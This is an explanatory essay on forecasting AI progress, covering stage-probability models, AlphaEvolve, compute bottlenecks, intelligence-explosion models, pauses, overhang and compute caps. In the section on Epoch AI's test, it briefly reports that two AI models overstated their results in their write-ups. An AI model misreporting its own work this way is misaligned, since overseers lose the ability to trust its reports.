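Some forecasters treat a chip shortage as one of several obstacles that could stop AI from arriving by a given date. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten things that must all go right and multiplies their probabilities. The forecast is for AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below human cost, which the paper takes to be $25 an hour.

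| Step, assuming success in the earlier ones | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
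| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising one | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The usual objection to multiplying the chances of each step is that the steps are correlated. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be easy and an 80% chance that it is hard. Each of five steps has a 90% chance of success in the easy case and a 30% chance in the hard case, or 42% overall. Multiplying 42% by itself five times gives 1.3%, but the true chance that all five steps succeed is 12%, almost entirely because of the easy case. Each success makes the easy case more likely, so after four successes the chance of the fifth is 87%, and a forecaster who still uses 42% has made a large error.

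Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is from 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by multiplying the probabilities of six stages, each about 50%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They say their percentages already assume success in the earlier steps, and that they would otherwise have put the chance of expanding chip production much lower. They also point out that some correlations go the other way, since governments that see powerful AI coming are more likely to regulate it or go to war over it. This is a good answer to the charge that they forgot about correlation, but it doesn't show that they raised the percentages enough. In the example above, the right adjustment more than doubles the chance of the last step.

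Timing also connects the steps. If the technical steps succeed by 2032, a war or depression in 2038 comes too late to stop them. In that case, the chance of avoiding every derailment should be higher than the combined 38% from the last five rows.

More than three years later, several of the technical steps look more likely. Models that train for months can complete software tasks that take a professional more than three working days, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI could learn such skills quickly. Their 16% for cost rests on an estimate that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's best guess. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800, so $25 would rent about 12 chips for an hour. Together they can do roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is far below Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for the brain but above Carlsmith's. Allyn-Feuer and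 Sanders also expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold in 15 years, while Epoch AI's rate of 1.49 times a year would give a 400-fold improvement if it lasted that long.

Chip production is growing quickly, as they assumed it would in a world on course for such AI. Robots that could do most physical work cheaply don't exist yet. The political steps are still unresolved, but AI's progress has already led to calls for delay, as they expected. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down.

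Raising the percentages for the technical steps isn't enough to make the target likely. If the first five rows are changed to 90%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 80% and the others stay the same, the result is 14%. Much of the remaining pessimism comes from the demand for robots and the five derailments.

The fixed deadline also makes it hard to see how much a chip shortage would matter. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could shut down most of the world's AI chip production. A four-year delay from the resulting shortage would make no difference to their forecast if the target would otherwise have been reached in 2035, but would count as complete failure if it would otherwise have been reached in 2041.

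## Whether AI can speed up its own research without more chips

A chip shortage would delay AI less if AI systems could do much of the research themselves, and they already do some of it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improves computer programs by trial and error. The system needs a starting program and an automatic test that scores every version. Google's Gemini language models propose changes, and AlphaEvolve tests each new version and stores it in a database. An evolutionary algorithm then picks versions from the database to show the models in the next round.

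| What AlphaEvolve worked on | Result by May 2025 |
|---|---|
| A matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| Scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power |
| A FlashAttention kernel | Up to 32.5% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips | Fewer bits for the same result |

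The first row shows why a large gain on one component can have little effect on total training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 19% of its own running time. If that cut total training time by 1%, the kernel took up about 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving equals a little over three days of ordinary progress. The labour saved may matter more, since AlphaEvolve reduced kernel tuning from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

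A year later, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, Google's own AI chips. AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit that the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called counterintuitive but efficient, and Google built it into the next generation of TPUs. It also found better rules for what to keep in fast memory in two days, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. Experts had probably tuned Klarna's code less than Gemini's, which would leave more room for improvement.

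Other models are good at this kind of work too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites developers' own tests, in which models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but did poorly on complex debugging. Optimisation suits AI because a program can score each attempt.

No kernel can exceed the chip's peak speed, and the best attention kernels are already close to it. AI-written kernels can therefore speed up progress for a while, but to keep research accelerating, AI would also have to find better training methods, data and model designs, which take far more compute to test than kernels do.

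### Three feedback loops

AI can contribute to its own progress through three feedback loops, and they run at very different speeds.

The software loop is the fastest because when AI helps develop a better kernel or training method, the company can immediately use it to train the next model.

In the chip design loop, AI helps design better chips, which are then used to train better AI. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years to develop. Much of that time goes into making and testing the chip, which a better designer can't speed up much.

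The chip production loop is slower still. AI can earn money to pay for more factories and data centres, or make the factories more productive. Substrate, which develops chip manufacturing technology, used AlphaEvolve to achieve a several-fold speedup in its simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. But factories and data centres still take time to build, and a large data centre alone takes about two years.

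*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a similar difference across all of science, with abundant AI labour speeding up fields that advance through reasoning or simulation much more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

Any sharp acceleration in AI progress within a year or two would have to come mostly from the software loop, in which AI improves the software used to build better AI. Forecasters call the extreme case a software-only intelligence explosion, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration with a fixed stock of chips.

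### The argument for a gradual transition

Tomasik thought such an explosion unlikely because AI depends on so many other fields. An AI system that rewrote its own code would soon have to wait for something else, such as faster chips, more electricity or new data. To keep accelerating, it would need all those fields to accelerate too. They are spread across the whole economy, so other sectors would change along with AI, and people would see the explosion coming.

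Hanson reached a similar conclusion by looking at how innovation usually works. Most progress comes from many small improvements by many groups that copy one another, so a single project rarely gets far ahead.

AlphaEvolve's early results fit this view, since they are small savings in different places. But they also show a weakness in it, because Google used the same system on kernels, job scheduling, chip circuits and databases, so one AI system can work on many inputs at once.

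The argument also assumes that nothing can replace the scarcest input. If clever researchers can learn as much from a few experiments as ordinary ones learn from many, a fixed stock of chips needn't limit their progress. AI could supply a huge number of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Whether that would be enough depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments.

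### Labour and experiments in one equation

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity function. It calculates research effort F from research compute K and labour L:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0 the inputs are perfect complements, like the ovens and flour in the bakery, and they become better substitutes as σ rises. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

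Suppose γ is 0.5 and a company starts with one unit of each input. AI then gives it a million times as much labour, but it gets no more chips.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 250,500 times |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. At 1 or above, it has none.

Whitfill and Wu then imagine an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, so labour grows along with algorithmic efficiency A. For the growth of A they use the idea-production equation, with F as the input:

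dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) F^λ

Here β measures how much harder each improvement makes the next one, and λ is below 1 if researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. In this notation, an explosion with fixed chips requires the following:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | β is negative |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ)λ is greater than β |
| σ above 1 | λ is greater than β |

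The first condition requires ideas to get easier to find as researchers use them up, in which case human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. The last condition could well be true, although the evidence from different fields is mixed. Whether a software-only explosion is plausible therefore depends largely on the value of σ.

### Two answers from the same 27 data points

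To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 firm-years, each of which is one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests the two are substitutes:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

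This gave an elasticity of 2.58. By that estimate, when compute gets ten times cheaper relative to wages, companies use about 380 times as much of it per employee.

The second version of the calculation counts experiments instead of raw compute. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need tests close to the size of the best current models. The number of such tests a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

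An invented example shows how the same figures can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while a company's training runs and research compute both grow 1,000-fold and its staff grows 2.6-fold. Compute per employee has risen 380-fold in response to a tenfold price change, so compute seems to replace labour very easily. But a frontier experiment now needs 1,000 times as much compute, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The company still runs the same number of these experiments, so the number per employee has fallen only 2.6-fold despite the hundredfold rise in their relative price. This suggests that labour can't easily replace experiments.

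Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate from Epoch AI, in which about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

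The size of the ratio wouldn't matter if it stayed the same, but holding it constant also fixes the number of frontier experiments. All the variation in experiments per employee then comes from the number of employees, which Whitfill and Wu warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate attributes too much of the growth in companies' compute to falling prices. Companies also bought more because larger models worked better and investors were willing to pay for them.

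The disagreement is about how far researchers can trust small experiments. The scale-dependent improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured show little benefit in small models, which favours the second version. But DeepSeek tested V3's techniques mostly on small models, and the techniques worked in the full run.

Companies could test this directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, but notes that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

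### More tasks and more AI workers

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) separates two ways AI can increase research output while the number of chips and people stays fixed. AI can become more capable, so that it can do a larger share of research tasks, or more efficient, so that each chip gets more of those tasks done. Tadepalli shows that an intelligence explosion needs both.

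If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do become the bottleneck. In his model, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most

human output / (1 − share automated)^2.56

That is about 6 times human output when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%. (The exponent reflects his assumption that researchers can partly make up for slow progress on one task with more work on others.)

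If only capability improves, the AI workforce never grows. Suppose a company's chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers. Automating more tasks spreads that work across a wider range of tasks, but the company's total research labor can never exceed that of 1,000 researchers plus its human staff.

Tadepalli then measures a return for each. The efficiency return is the number of times AI's efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If it is above 1, each round of research improves efficiency by more than enough to support the next round. He estimates that the efficiency of running AI models has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07.

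He measures capability by METR's time horizon. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still have to do. He counts only the horizon growth that comes from software, which gives a capability return of 3.45. METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months would raise this to about 4.1, but efficiency would still be the weaker of the two.

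Both returns are above 1, so the best estimates imply an explosion. But a 7% drop in the efficiency return would be enough to prevent it, and all the inputs are uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
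| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He stresses that 49% is the share of simulations across the range of published evidence that led to an explosion, not the probability of one. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency improvement led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

His efficiency figure combines four estimates that differ widely. The lowest, about 9% a year, counts only the scale-independent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found, and by itself would give a return of 0.1. The highest, about 3.2-fold a year, is based on the falling price of running open-weight models and would give 1.36.

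Tadepalli's figure for the other half of the ratio, the growth of research input, is also open to question because it counts only staff, and experimental compute has grown too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that all research inputs together tripled each year. At that rate, his efficiency return falls to 0.84.

More importantly, the only compute in Tadepalli's model runs AI researchers, not experiments, so they never have to wait for chips to test their ideas. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, many of the explosions in his simulations would stall for lack of experiments. The model also leaves out some reasons to expect faster progress. It assumes that people always do some of the tasks, and it gives no special role to AI that is better than the best human researchers at choosing what to study.

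### How strong the loop is today

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) examines whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. It measures ability with Epoch AI's general capabilities index, on which doubling a model's effective compute adds about 4.5 points. The paper estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling efficiency has taken about twice the research inputs.

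The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research productivity, which is about 15% per point.

The observed gain seems to be lower than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is a compound gain of 9% a point. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

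The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research. But the benefit per point seems to be rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so a past average doesn't rule out a self-sustaining loop soon.

This result is compatible with Tadepalli's. He calculates what would eventually happen if past rates of improvement continued with chips and staff fixed, while the September paper estimates how much AI helps now. Both put the return on research effort close to 1, so small changes in the data can reverse the conclusion.

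### How two forecasting models treat experiments

The AI Futures Project's forecasts account for the compute used in experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides future AI progress into three stages. AI first automates all of a leading company's coding. It then matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from the results. In the last stage, AI improves itself without human help until it is far better than people at almost all mental work.

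Automated coding helps less and less because the company can write programs quickly but has only so many chips to run them on. The model's central assumption about labour and compute, as summarised by METR, corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, which makes the two slight complements.

Under Whitfill and Wu's first condition, this should rule out an explosion with fixed chips. The AI Futures Model can still produce one because of research taste. A researcher who picks better experiments learns more from each, which has much the same effect as having more chips. If AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, that alone accelerates progress. In other simulations, the acceleration fades and further progress depends on getting more compute.

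Some evidence suggests that AI's research taste is improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This is the company's own data, and the comparison tested choosing the next step in a project, which is easier than choosing a project.

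The AI Futures Model gave one of the forecasters behind it a 26% chance that fully automated coding would lead to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these by hand to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out automated chip design and production. The three-year estimate rose more, which is consistent with gains from automating chip design and production taking longer to arrive.

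His median for fully automated coding was mid-2032 in December 2025, before the project's update to mid-2028 and mid-2030 early the next year.

In February 2026 METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* reduced the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to 8. It has no separate research taste, and AI never takes over every task. The pace of research depends on human labour L, the share of tasks automated f, and compute C:

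pace of research ∝ (L / (1 − f))^a × C^z

In METR's model, as in Davidson's, people move to the tasks that AI can't do, so automating 99% of the tasks is like having 100 times as many researchers. But METR gives labour (a) only 12 to 35% of the total weight and compute (z) the rest. With values near the middle of METR's ranges, a is about 0.21 and z about 0.69. A hundredfold increase in labour then makes research only 2.6 times as fast if the number of chips stays the same. METR expects compute to grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, which by itself makes research 1.9 times as fast every year.

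METR's model gives a median date of 2032 for 99% automation of AI R&D, and research output 300 to 3,000 times today's by 2035. This increase comes from AI labour combined with many more chips. If chips and staff stopped growing, progress in the model would keep slowing down for every combination of parameters within METR's ranges, so the model does not forecast a software-only explosion.

The AI Futures Model and METR's model give fairly similar dates for when AI will do nearly all the work of AI research, but they differ on whether a company could then keep speeding up its research with the chips it already has. Much of the difference comes from research taste, and nobody has yet measured how fast that improves over many years.

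### What six weeks without a new model would cost

Anthropic's recent delay of its next model is a small test case. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the main training by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve its security and its methods for keeping models in line with human values. In December the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

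The effect is so small because the delay stops one training run but not the research behind it. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments, and its competitors haven't stopped. The January run can use any methods researchers discover in the meantime. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, six weeks of progress makes the run about 13% more efficient.

Anthropic's researchers mainly lose six weeks of help from the new model. If it would have made their work 6% faster (an illustrative figure, not one from the AI Futures Project), they lose 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of progress, by going without it for 42 days. They would lose much more if each new model made research several times faster, as it might late in an intelligence explosion.

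Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called the six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic could lose its position among them even if AI progress overall hardly slowed.

Limiting experiments at every company would have a larger effect. With the same middle values as above, halving everyone's compute would slow research by about 38% in METR's simple model.

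### A method the models couldn't find

All these models assume that AI will be able to do the creative parts of AI research, or at least a growing share of them. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 by asking two AI models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the AI models had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also overstated their results in their write-ups.

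This is only one task, but it is closer to what a software-only explosion needs than most of AlphaEvolve's successes. AlphaEvolve improves an existing program and gets a clear score for each attempt. Someone who wants a better training method has to decide which idea is worth a compute-intensive experiment and judge honestly whether it worked. More chips would allow more attempts, but the two models had a fair number of attempts and got little from them, so research taste, as well as compute, seems to have been a bottleneck.

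Epoch AI also tried two newer models. They did better, though neither fully solved the task, and both had already been exposed to the human method. Repeating the test with the next generation of models will require an unpublished discovery.

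## Which fields of research matter most

Governments and foundations choose which research to fund, so they have some influence over the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wants them to use it for "differential technological development", speeding up technologies that make the future safer and slowing down those that make it more dangerous. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) applies this idea to two fields that AI draws on, brain research and computer hardware. The choice is complicated in both fields because funding one technology also speeds up others.

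### Brain emulation and its by-product

Bostrom calls two technologies coupled if developing one tends to lead to the other. His main example is whole brain emulation, and the argument has five steps:

1. An emulation may be safer than AI that engineers design from scratch, because it would inherit human values and people already know a lot about how humans behave.
2. To build one, researchers must learn how the brain works in great detail.
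3. Long before they can copy a whole brain, they will probably know enough to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain.
4. Neuromorphic AI is probably the least safe of the three. It would be messier than designed AI, and it wouldn't have an emulation's human values.
5. Hastening emulation could therefore bring the most dangerous kind of AI first.

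Bostrom stated the third step in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, writing that work on emulation would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI". He is also unsure about the first step. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary for an online reading group on the book, he notes that copying a person's values may require a more exact emulation than copying a useful worker, and that humans are often not very nice.

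Emulation also wouldn't remove the need to make designed AI safe, since someone would probably build it later. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if designed AI comes first and 40% if neuromorphic AI does. If emulation comes first, there is a 5% risk then and a 10% risk when designed AI follows, for a total of 14.5%. A crash programme in brain research that overtakes designed AI would then lower the risk only if it had more than a 78% chance of producing emulation before neuromorphic AI.

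Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepted most of this but thought emulation was still worth pursuing. He argued that the later step to designed AI would be much safer if emulations carried it out. People would probably choose to copy unusually clever and ethical individuals, and the copies might think 1,000 times as fast as a person. But he also noted that if companies copied workers for profit, they would select for productivity rather than ethics, and fiercer competition might lead them to skip safeguards.

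Eth proposed to address the coupling problem by funding a specific tool, nanoscale neural probes, which would record activity inside a living brain at a scale finer than a single cell. He thinks emulation needs such probes, while neuromorphic AI could manage without them, so they would help emulation more. They would also help neuromorphic AI overtake designed AI, but he expects that effect to matter less. Emulation and neuromorphic AI both come from brain research and may arrive close together, so a five-year advantage is more likely to change which of them comes first than whether neuromorphic AI arrives before designed AI.

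The probes don't exist yet, and Zanichelli and colleagues, in their 2025 report on brain emulation, expect that nobody will ever record every neuron in a human brain. If they are right, Eth's reasoning is an argument against brain research, because he warns that neuroscience without the probes favours neuromorphic AI.

Katja Grace, who led the reading group, questioned another supposed advantage of emulation, that it would give society more time to adjust. She saw an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation, since an emulation without one essential ingredient may do nothing useful, and adding that ingredient could make a large difference at once. She also warned that a long chain of detailed arguments like Bostrom's can be brittle.

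### What AI's progress has done to the question

The choice Bostrom and Eth considered, between emulating brains and designing AI without copying them, is mostly out of date. Bostrom thought promoting emulation made more sense if emulation and AI were likely to arrive at about the same time. That no longer looks likely, because designed AI is so far ahead. Even if extra funding brought human emulation forward by 20 years, it would probably still come after very capable AI.

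The neuromorphic half of the argument has held up better. Neuroscientists could still discover how the brain learns from so little data, and AI companies could use the discovery within months. If Byrnes is right that such a method would need very little training compute, these companies already own enough chips to run it on a very large scale.

Brain research might also make AI safer, as Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues argued in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). People cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without constantly hurting themselves, understand what others mean and cooperate. The paper proposes several ways to give AI systems these abilities, such as training models partly on recordings from brains or trying to work out which rewards the brain uses to train itself. Neuroscientists have also spent decades studying what groups of neurons represent, and some of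 their methods transfer to artificial networks.

These projects differ a lot in how much they might speed AI up. Methods for reading a network's internal activity help only a little with building a stronger one, while a discovery about how the cortex learns would help a lot. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers learning, which includes the inborn reactions behind compassion. He wants researchers to understand the steering part first. The distinction is sensible, but a neuroscience funder can't easily enforce it, because a map of a mouse brain would show both parts.

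Someone mainly concerned with safety has the strongest reason to support specific projects of this kind, and only weak reasons to speed up or slow down neuroscience as a whole. Neuroscience has contributed little to AI's recent progress, so slowing it would delay AI only slightly, and it would deprive patients of new treatments.

### Faster chips and the hardware overhang

Bostrom concluded that faster progress in hardware is probably bad on balance. It brings AI sooner, so people have less time to prepare. It lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built. It also puts powerful AI within reach of small projects, which he expects to be less careful. Finally, it can create a hardware overhang, a stock of chips larger than current methods can use well, so that a better method brings a sudden jump in capability.

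Kenzi Amodei, whom Grace interviewed for *Superintelligence 27*, thought he was probably right but had underrated the danger of waiting. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have found no sign of a civilisation that spread among them, so at least one step towards becoming such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step still lies ahead of humanity, it probably isn't a runaway AI, because an AI that spread through space would be just as visible. Other dangers would then deserve more weight, and delay would be less safe than it seems. One participant replied that an AI could destroy a civilisation without colonising anything.

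Whether an overhang develops depends on what limits AI progress. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined the common argument that cheap computing power will exceed the human brain's within decades, and that the software will follow within another two decades. The claim about software is the weak one. Sandberg (2010) pointed out in *Why early singularities are softer* that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that research has to happen in sequence because each experiment depends on the last, in which case 10,000 people working for one year can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

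Shulman and Sandberg concluded that the harder the software is to develop, the later and more sudden the transition to human-level AI should be. If software is easy, human-level AI arrives early, when running one copy takes nearly all the computing power a project can afford. Few chips are left to run more copies, so the growth of hardware limits further progress. If software is hard, chips keep improving while researchers search for the right methods, so a project can run many copies once the search succeeds. If chips improved at 1.49-fold a year, the recent rate for AI chips, then after a 20-year search the budget for one copy would pay for about 2,900.

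The past decade looks more like the early case, since developers have trained each leading model with about as much compute as they could get. But Shulman and Sandberg overlook how much more compute it takes to train a neural network than to run it. Generating one token with Llama 3 405B takes two FLOP per weight, or 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, enough to generate 47 trillion tokens. If a human-level model of that size had to produce ten tokens a second to keep up with a person, those tokens would amount to about 650,000 years of full-time work. Limited memory bandwidth would reduce the figure, and a model that thinks at length would need more tokens, but a developer able to train such a model could still run many copies as soon as training finished. An early transition is therefore likely to be less gradual than their 2010 argument implies.

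Sandberg considered three ways to avoid a late and sudden transition: removing the obstacles to AI software now, hurrying brain emulation, or slowing Moore's law. He thought the first was probably very hard and doubted that anyone would want the third. Emulation could also arrive late and suddenly if neuroscience took longest, because computing power would accumulate in the meantime. So far, computing power has accumulated in roughly this way while neuroscience has lagged.

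### Whether a pause builds the same overhang

Critics of a pause in AI development use a version of this argument. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang as how much leading companies could quickly improve their systems if they were allowed to, especially with larger training runs. Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) illustrates the worry with a five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train much larger models than before as soon as it ended.

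How bad this would be depends on how fast usable compute grows during the pause. Without a pause, the compute in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If developers could use all the additional compute as soon as a three-year pause ended, the remaining delay in years would be

3 − ln(jump) / ln(5)

| Yearly growth in available compute during the pause | Jump in training compute at the end | Remaining delay |
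|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 64 times | 0.4 years |
| 2.5 times (recent growth in chip sales) | 16 times | 1.3 years |
| 1.49 times (better chips, same spending) | 3.3 times | 2.3 years |

The first row comes from a commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The commenter assumed a new generation of gaming graphics cards every year, each four times as fast as the last, which is much too optimistic. New generations have arrived roughly every two years.

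*Against “argument from overhang risk”* notes that people often don't make clear whether they are arguing that a pause would do net harm or only that it would help less than it seems to. The table supports the weaker claim, because every row still leaves some delay and safety researchers would have had the full three years to work. The stronger claim needs a further reason, such as that a 16-fold jump is much more dangerous than the same growth spread over 20 months. That is plausible, because developers could skip several generations of models from which they would otherwise have learned what goes wrong.

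Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog replied that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, while AI progress may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not AI is paused. This is a good reason not to rely on the historical cases. But chip supply might not grow as fast during a pause as before it, since companies that can't train new models have less reason to buy chips.

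### Limits on research compute

Most proposals in 2026 call for "pacing" AI instead of pausing it. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast AI development proceeds, but says nobody has settled what this means in practice. Some versions don't limit compute. For example, Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Other versions would limit the compute that companies use for research.

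Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose one of the most concrete limits on research that makes AI more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research and 19% to serve customers. They would cap the research at 15% and move the freed compute to customers and safety research. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify each by whether it helps to make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they consider too little by itself.

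A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Lowering research's share of the company's compute from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If total compute grows between 2.5-fold and fivefold a year, research compute will return to its original level after 11 to 19 months. A cap on the share therefore works like a one-time delay. To hold research compute down for longer, a regulator would have to keep lowering the share or limit the total.

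A fixed limit on total compute is simple to check, because chips are physical objects that come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. But the limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency rose at a rate within Epoch AI's interval of 2-fold to 50-fold a year, then after two years the largest permitted training run could achieve what would now take 4 to 2,500 times as much compute. The increase would be smaller if the limit also slowed research on algorithms, or if most gains depended on scale. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) cites DeepSeek to argue that fixed compute thresholds quickly become outdated.

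Better systems software is less of a problem, because it can't make a chip run faster than its peak speed. Meta reached 41% of that peak when it trained Llama 3, so better software could have weakened a limit on chip-hours by at most a factor of 2.4. It wouldn't weaken a limit on FLOP, because a better kernel mostly does the same arithmetic in less time.

Algorithms also spread more easily than chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. Besides distilling American models, Chinese developers copy methods that others have shown to work and pick up ideas from blog posts, spies and conversations at parties. The article concludes that limits on American companies would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it, because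 Chinese companies would have less to copy. Export controls make it more likely that the US would keep some of its lead, because they already keep China short of chips.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* identifies further gaps. Even if companies had to use all their chips to serve customers, they could stockpile training data in advance, and their engineers could keep making models cheaper to run. The group also worries that when an international agreement ends, chips that had been idle or doing other work would become "dry tinder" for very fast progress, which is the overhang problem again. Moving chips from research to customers earns money while the limit lasts, but a company could move them back very quickly.

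One way to deal with better algorithms is to limit results instead of inputs. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a shared limit based on how well models predict text they haven't seen. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and lower scores are better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants companies to agree not to go below a certain score until they can better understand and monitor their models.

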